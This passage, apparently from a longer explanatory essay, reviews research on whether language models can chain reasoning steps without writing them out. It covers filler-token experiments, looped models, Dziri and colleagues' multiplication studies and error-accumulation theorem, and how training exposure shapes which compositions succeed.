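A model also does not have to take the hops in order. The doubling construction works on later parts of a chain before it finishes the earlier ones, and a trained model could do something similar. It could prepare to select a capital while it is still identifying Hamlet's country. Studies that look for the first hop in the lower layers and the second hop above them could miss this.

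### Dots, numbers and repeated questions

If written steps help mainly by giving a model more computation, meaningless text might help too. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 by having LaMDA 137B write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, the model scored about 6% with dots, no better than with answer-only prompts, and about 14% with a chain of thought.

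The theory suggests this is because dots can add parallel work but not the serial work that a word problem seems to need. Each dot gives the model another position to work with, but the dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it sends no result back to the first layer. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore doesn't get any longer.

By 2026, however, filler had begun to help. In the January test that linked facts through numbers, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. Gemini 3 Pro also improved. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. The gains were large only for the most capable models.

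These results don't contradict the theory, because more positions can help even if no chain gets longer. A model could use them to retrieve several possible middle answers at once, or to look up facts it might need later. Repeating the question also helps because each word can draw only on what comes before it, so words in the second copy can draw on the whole question. The test didn't examine the models' layers, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

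The two experiments also differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The 2022 model was much weaker and was tested on math word problems rather than linked facts. It also had to write the dots itself, while the later models received the filler in the prompt. A model may need to learn to use filler positions, and LaMDA may never have learned this.

The same researcher ran a second test that separates parallel work from serial work more clearly. In the easier version, models had to recall two numbers and add them, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. A model can look up both at the same time. In the harder version, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is known.

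| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

These models can easily name an element from its atomic number. If the extra lookup had been as reliable as it is alone, the scores in the second column would have nearly matched those in the first. The two versions used slightly different facts, because the harder one never started from an atomic number, but that can hardly explain a 78-point drop. A lookup was much harder when it depended on an earlier result than when the two could run in parallel.

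Demonstrations and repeated questions were also partly interchangeable. Without demonstrations, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 64.7% of the sums when the prompt gave the question once and 84.7% when it repeated the question five times. Adding ten demonstrations to the repeated questions raised the score by only one percentage point. The demonstrations may have helped here less by explaining the task than through some effect that repetition could also produce. The researcher had no explanation for this effect.

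### Looping in GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent improvement in unwritten reasoning came from a looped model, GPT-6 Astra. One question in a September 2026 test of its multi-hop reasoning asked for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Astra also made no mistakes on a longer version, in which it first had to identify the country from its flag, then the country's national drink, then the grain.

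Greater depth alone is an unlikely explanation. The researcher who ran the test estimated that the longest chain of operations in Astra's forward pass is less than twice as long as in GPT-4, which scored below 10% on two-hop questions in the January test. The researcher suggested instead that looping gives a model more chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. The loop also passes on the full list of numbers at each position, which can hold much more information than a single written token. Zhang and colleagues' small model benefited from its loop in a similar way.

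The researcher says OpenAI attributed the improvement to the model's greater intelligence rather than to its loop. Both explanations could be true, since a more capable model may also store facts in forms that are easier to reuse. Astra and Sol differ in more than their layers, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain comes from looping.

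## Familiar patterns: how training exposure decides which compositions work

In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones, although the procedure is the same. One explanation for such drops is that models succeed on combinations of steps that resemble their training data and fail on new ones, even when they can do each step correctly. If so, training on the right examples should fix the failure without changing the model's architecture.

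### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, represents tasks as computation graphs. Each node is a value that comes up in solving the problem, and arrows run from each value to the results calculated from it. For 7 × 49 by long multiplication, the graph starts with the digits in the question (7, 4 and 9) and ends with the answer, 343.

| Calculation | Result | What it depends on |
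|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63, so write 3 and carry 6 | Digits in the question |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | Digits in the question |
| 28 + 6 | 34 | 7 × 4 and the carry from 7 × 9 |
| Join 34 and 3 | 343 | The two results above |

Longer numbers make the graph deeper, because more calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. They also make it wider, because the solver has to keep track of more values at once.

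The next table gives accuracy with answer-only prompts. GPT-3 here is text-davinci-003.

| Digits in the two numbers | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 and 2 | 49% | 88% |
| 3 and 3 | 9% | 56% |
| 4 and 3 | 4% | 18% |
| 4 and 4 | 0% | 3% |

The demonstrations made little difference. GPT-3 scored 9% on three-digit numbers with or without them, and GPT-4's scores of 59% and 4% came from prompts with no demonstrations.

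Demonstrations that showed every one-digit multiplication, every carry and the final addition helped much more. In a summary of the work, also titled *Faith and fate*, Dziri (2023) reports that these demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit numbers from 59% to 92%. On the most complex problems, accuracy stayed near zero.

### What fine-tuning extended

To test whether GPT-3 had simply had too little practice at multiplication, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million problems with their answers, up to four-digit by two-digit numbers. They held back a tenth of the problems for testing. The model did very well on these, so it had done more than memorize answers, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems.

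Training on written steps had the same limit. After training on full worked solutions to problems of up to three digits by two, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed completely on problems with deeper or wider graphs. Continuing to train long after accuracy had stopped rising cost $50,000 for answers alone and $40,000 for worked solutions, and it did not improve results on larger problems.

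Training on problems of every size soon becomes impractical. Dziri and colleagues calculated that there are about 9.1 billion multiplication problems of up to five digits by five digits, and that fine-tuning GPT-3 on worked solutions to all of them would cost about $700 million.

Training on problems of the right size is not always enough either. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, with each digit as its own token, but it still failed on new three-digit problems. UChicago News, in *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, describes a similar result for models with 2 to 12 layers, which all scored below 1% on four-digit numbers after standard training. The researchers in that study attributed the failures to the models not having learned to store intermediate results and retrieve them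 for later digits. Unfamiliarity therefore can't fully explain why models fail without written steps.

### Right answers from familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues argue that models often solve a problem by matching parts of its graph to parts that appeared in training. For example, the graph for 7 × 849 contains nearly all of the graph for 7 × 49. If 7 × 49 = 343 appeared often in training, a model can keep the last two digits, 43, carry the 3, and compute 7 × 8 + 3 = 59 to reach the correct answer, 5,943. The full procedure gives the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal that the model skipped the steps that produce 343. The shortcut fails when a problem contains a large piece that never appeared in training.

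To look for such matching, the researchers examined the fine-tuned GPT-3's written solutions. For each value in a solution, they took the sub-graph of everything that went into it and counted how often that sub-graph appeared in the fine-tuning data. Sub-graphs from problems that GPT-3 got right appeared there significantly more often than those from problems it got wrong. This is a correlation, and rare sub-graphs may also be harder to calculate.

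GPT-3's written steps were often wrong even when its answer was right. Its training on worked solutions included no four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, and 82.3% of its correct answers to problems of this size followed steps with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the products from its original training text. But there are 810,000 problems of this size, and GPT-3 solved 21% of them with answer-only prompts. It may have calculated some answers directly, without using the steps it had written.

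Wrong answers can also be partly right. When GPT-4 multiplied four-digit numbers without demonstrations, it got the last digit right almost every time and the first two digits right 99% of the time, but the last two digits right only 58% of the time. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can find it from a times table. The first digits of the product depend mostly on the numbers' first digits. The middle digits depend on many more parts of the graph.

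Some newer small models also calculate parts of an answer. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 multiplications without written steps. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of the three-digit problems. Across problems of all sizes, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Recalling whole products would not produce this pattern. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect, so it may depend on how a model was trained or how it splits numbers into tokens.

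### The theorem about accumulating errors

Dziri and colleagues also proved that accuracy has to fall as tasks grow, under certain assumptions. Suppose a procedure applies the same step n times, each time to the previous result. Let ε be the chance that the model gets a step wrong when its input is right. Let c be the highest chance that it returns to the correct result after an error. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

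sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The part with ε covers solutions that were right and stayed right, and the part with c covers those that recovered from an error. As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). With no recovery, the formula reduces to the pⁿ rule for independent errors. The table shows the highest accuracy the theorem allows when the model gets 1% of steps wrong.

| Chance of recovery at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
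|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 9% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Much therefore depends on how often a model recovers from an error. Dziri and colleagues assume that the chance of recovery, c, is far smaller than the error rate, ε, because a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once without checking it. A model that checks its work can return to an earlier correct step, so its c may be much higher than its ε.

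The theorem also assumes a fixed error rate, which doesn't fit GPT-4's drop from 59% accuracy on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication. A three-digit problem takes nine one-digit multiplications and a four-digit problem takes 16, so at a fixed error rate per multiplication, accuracy would have fallen only to about 39%. Either the individual steps must have become less reliable, or the model had trouble combining them.

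For tasks that apply a step to many inputs in parallel and then combine the results, the theorem also assumes that errors are independent. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick et al., 2026) tested this assumption by asking GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many errors occurred next to columns that added up to 9 or 10, where a model can easily carry a 1 by mistake or forget to carry it. These errors were largely independent. But models also misaligned the two numbers, and the rate of these errors rose and fell as the numbers got longer, probably because of how the models split them into tokens. Some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones.

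The theorem applies to any procedure with a fixed error rate, including a person working by hand. It doesn't involve training data, so it doesn't support the claim that models rely on familiar patterns. It also doesn't set a practical limit by itself, because a model that made one error in a million steps would still complete a thousand steps correctly 99.9% of the time.

### Multiplication in 2025 and 2026

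Leading models can now multiply far longer numbers if they can write out their reasoning. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 solved 14.2% of 500 multiplications with minimum reasoning, using an average of 21 tokens, and 97.8% with maximum reasoning, using an average of 8,749. The researchers told GPT-5 not to use a calculator but could not check whether it did. The open model GPT OSS 120B, for which hidden tools are less of a concern, scored 87.2%.

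*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplication problems, ranging from two-digit to nine-digit numbers, five times each. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had answered all 35 correctly. In May 2025, the scoring program had marked no model correct on the nine-digit problem, but it had rounded the expected answer, so that result is unreliable. Both numbers in that problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, have their digits in sequence, so the answer may also appear in training text.

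### Common numbers and rare numbers

Even very small numbers differ in how often they appear in training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could measure this because they used GPT-J and GPT-Neo, open models whose training text, the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, then tested the models on multiplication and addition with a first number below 100 and a second number up to 50.

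The gap in the table is accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers minus accuracy on the least common tenth. All scores are for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In the last two rows, the prompt replaced "times" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations before carrying it out.

| Task | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
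| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 2 | 3.1% | 14.1 points |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 points |

Extra demonstrations of "#" helped mainly with common numbers. Even the rare numbers had appeared millions of times in the training data.

Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier for anyone to multiply. This probably accounts for part of the gap. It is a weaker explanation for why GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, a less common number of almost the same size.

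The model did learn one general rule, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With eight demonstrations, it did this almost perfectly, with very little gap between common and rare numbers.

### Reversing words into a likely sentence

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to reverse sequences of words. It was right 97% of the time when the correct output was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. A program that followed the reversal rule would be equally accurate on both.

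McCoy and colleagues had predicted this, because a model trained to predict likely text can tend toward ordinary wording even when a task has only one correct output. They found similar effects in other tasks, including a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet.

| Task for GPT-4 | What differed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence of words | Probable or improbable output | 97% or 53% |
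| Decode a shift cipher | Probable or improbable output | 51% or 13% |
| Encode a 13-place shift cipher | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |

The bias toward familiar text can be strong enough to replace a whole sentence. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, which is over 100 times more common on the internet. Code-davinci-002 had made a similar mistake when it joined n, e, s and n into "ness" instead of "nesn".

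The effect extends to combinations of arithmetic steps. In another example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which uses the same operations in a less familiar combination, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The researchers chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, so the gaps are probably larger than in everyday use. GPT-4 also reversed more than half of the improbable sequences correctly, so it could often follow the rule without help from a likely answer.

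### Facts learned apart and together

For multi-hop questions, researchers can control training exposure by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 chains of two facts. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts in every chain, with each fact in a separate document and in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. They tested the models on the two-hop questions from the other 243 chains.

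The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the test questions. Training on 450 other chains had not given them a general ability to combine new facts.

Models did better when the facts were less isolated. They could combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or prompt, and they could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. Many texts name Python's creator, so the training data probably included that fact in many more forms than it did an invented birthplace.

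Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second facts, but this did not help. Zhang and colleagues had repaired their 8-layer transformer by training its later layers, but on facts supplied as internal representations instead of text. Storing a fact in a later layer may be useless if the layer recognizes it only as ordinary input.

Real training text rarely keeps facts so far apart. Developers usually pack several documents into each training sequence to save computing power. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how well models answer multi-hop questions in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They trained open models further on the Wikipedia articles used in two question sets. Each packed sequence contained articles linked to the same question, including some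 that didn't help answer it. The table shows how many questions Llama 3.2 3B then answered correctly.

| Articles per training sequence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 67.5% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 77.3% |

Packing helped only when the model could use one article while reading another and the researchers regrouped the articles on every pass through the data. That supports the idea that seeing related facts together matters. But the models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so this did not test whether they could reason without writing out intermediate steps. Part of the gain came from recalling the right articles more accurately. Packed training also had to process more documents before performance stopped improving.

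*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026) separated exposure from knowledge more strictly. It used 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six personal details such as a birthday. Every person had an ordinary biography in the training text. For one group, the text also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. The remaining people never appeared in such a statement, even as the person in the middle. The researchers tried nine forms of extra training text. The table gives a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on two-hop questions for four of them.

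| Two-hop statements in the training text | Exposed people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the middle person | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 76% | 1% |

With the most successful training text, the model still answered 82% of single-hop questions about the other people correctly, so missing facts can't explain its score of 1%. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% for all the people. The researchers conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Some of its successes may be little more than recall of combined statements from the training text.

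The study used small models and artificial text with only two kinds of relationship. Ordinary text mentions the same facts in far more settings, and the study doesn't show whether that variety could replace deliberate training on combinations.

### When nobody has asked the question before

The obvious objection to this explanation is that models can answer new questions. GPT-6 Astra often answered four- or five-hop questions that a researcher had written in September 2026. GPT-5 also can't have memorized the products of 15-digit numbers, since there are nearly 10³⁰ possible pairs. These results refute the explanation if exposure means having seen the whole question or its answer.

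Exposure to the parts remains a possible explanation. Long multiplication uses only 100 pairs of digits and a limited set of carries, so a model that writes out every step can handle a huge new graph as a series of small, familiar ones. Familiar steps were not enough for the fine-tuned GPT-3, though, because it also had to organize more of them than its training solutions contained. Current models have had far more training of other kinds, including rewards for correct answers.

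Such rewards can make a skill reliable even when few training examples show it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models trained on multiplication examples, only some of which included worked steps. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included steps, the models' most likely answers were almost always wrong. When the models instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of examples with steps. The models had apparently learned the procedure from that minority of examples but seldom used it, so the skill could look absent after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of their most likely answers from near zero to 100%.

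When a model answers a factual question without writing out the steps, its success may depend on whether its training data used each fact in the way the question requires. Many texts use an element's atomic number as one step in a longer calculation or explanation, so a model may have learned to look up the element from a number it has just worked out. That could help it with a chain of steps nobody had written before, but would not help with an invented fact that had appeared only on its own.

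This version of the explanation could fit every result, because almost any new question shares some part with older text. It can be tested only if researchers specify beforehand which kind of exposure should matter. Experiments with invented facts meet this condition, and repeating Balesni and colleagues' experiment on Astra would extend the test to a leading model. If Astra could combine two invented facts from separate documents without writing out intermediate steps, it would show that prior exposure to those facts together isn't necessary.
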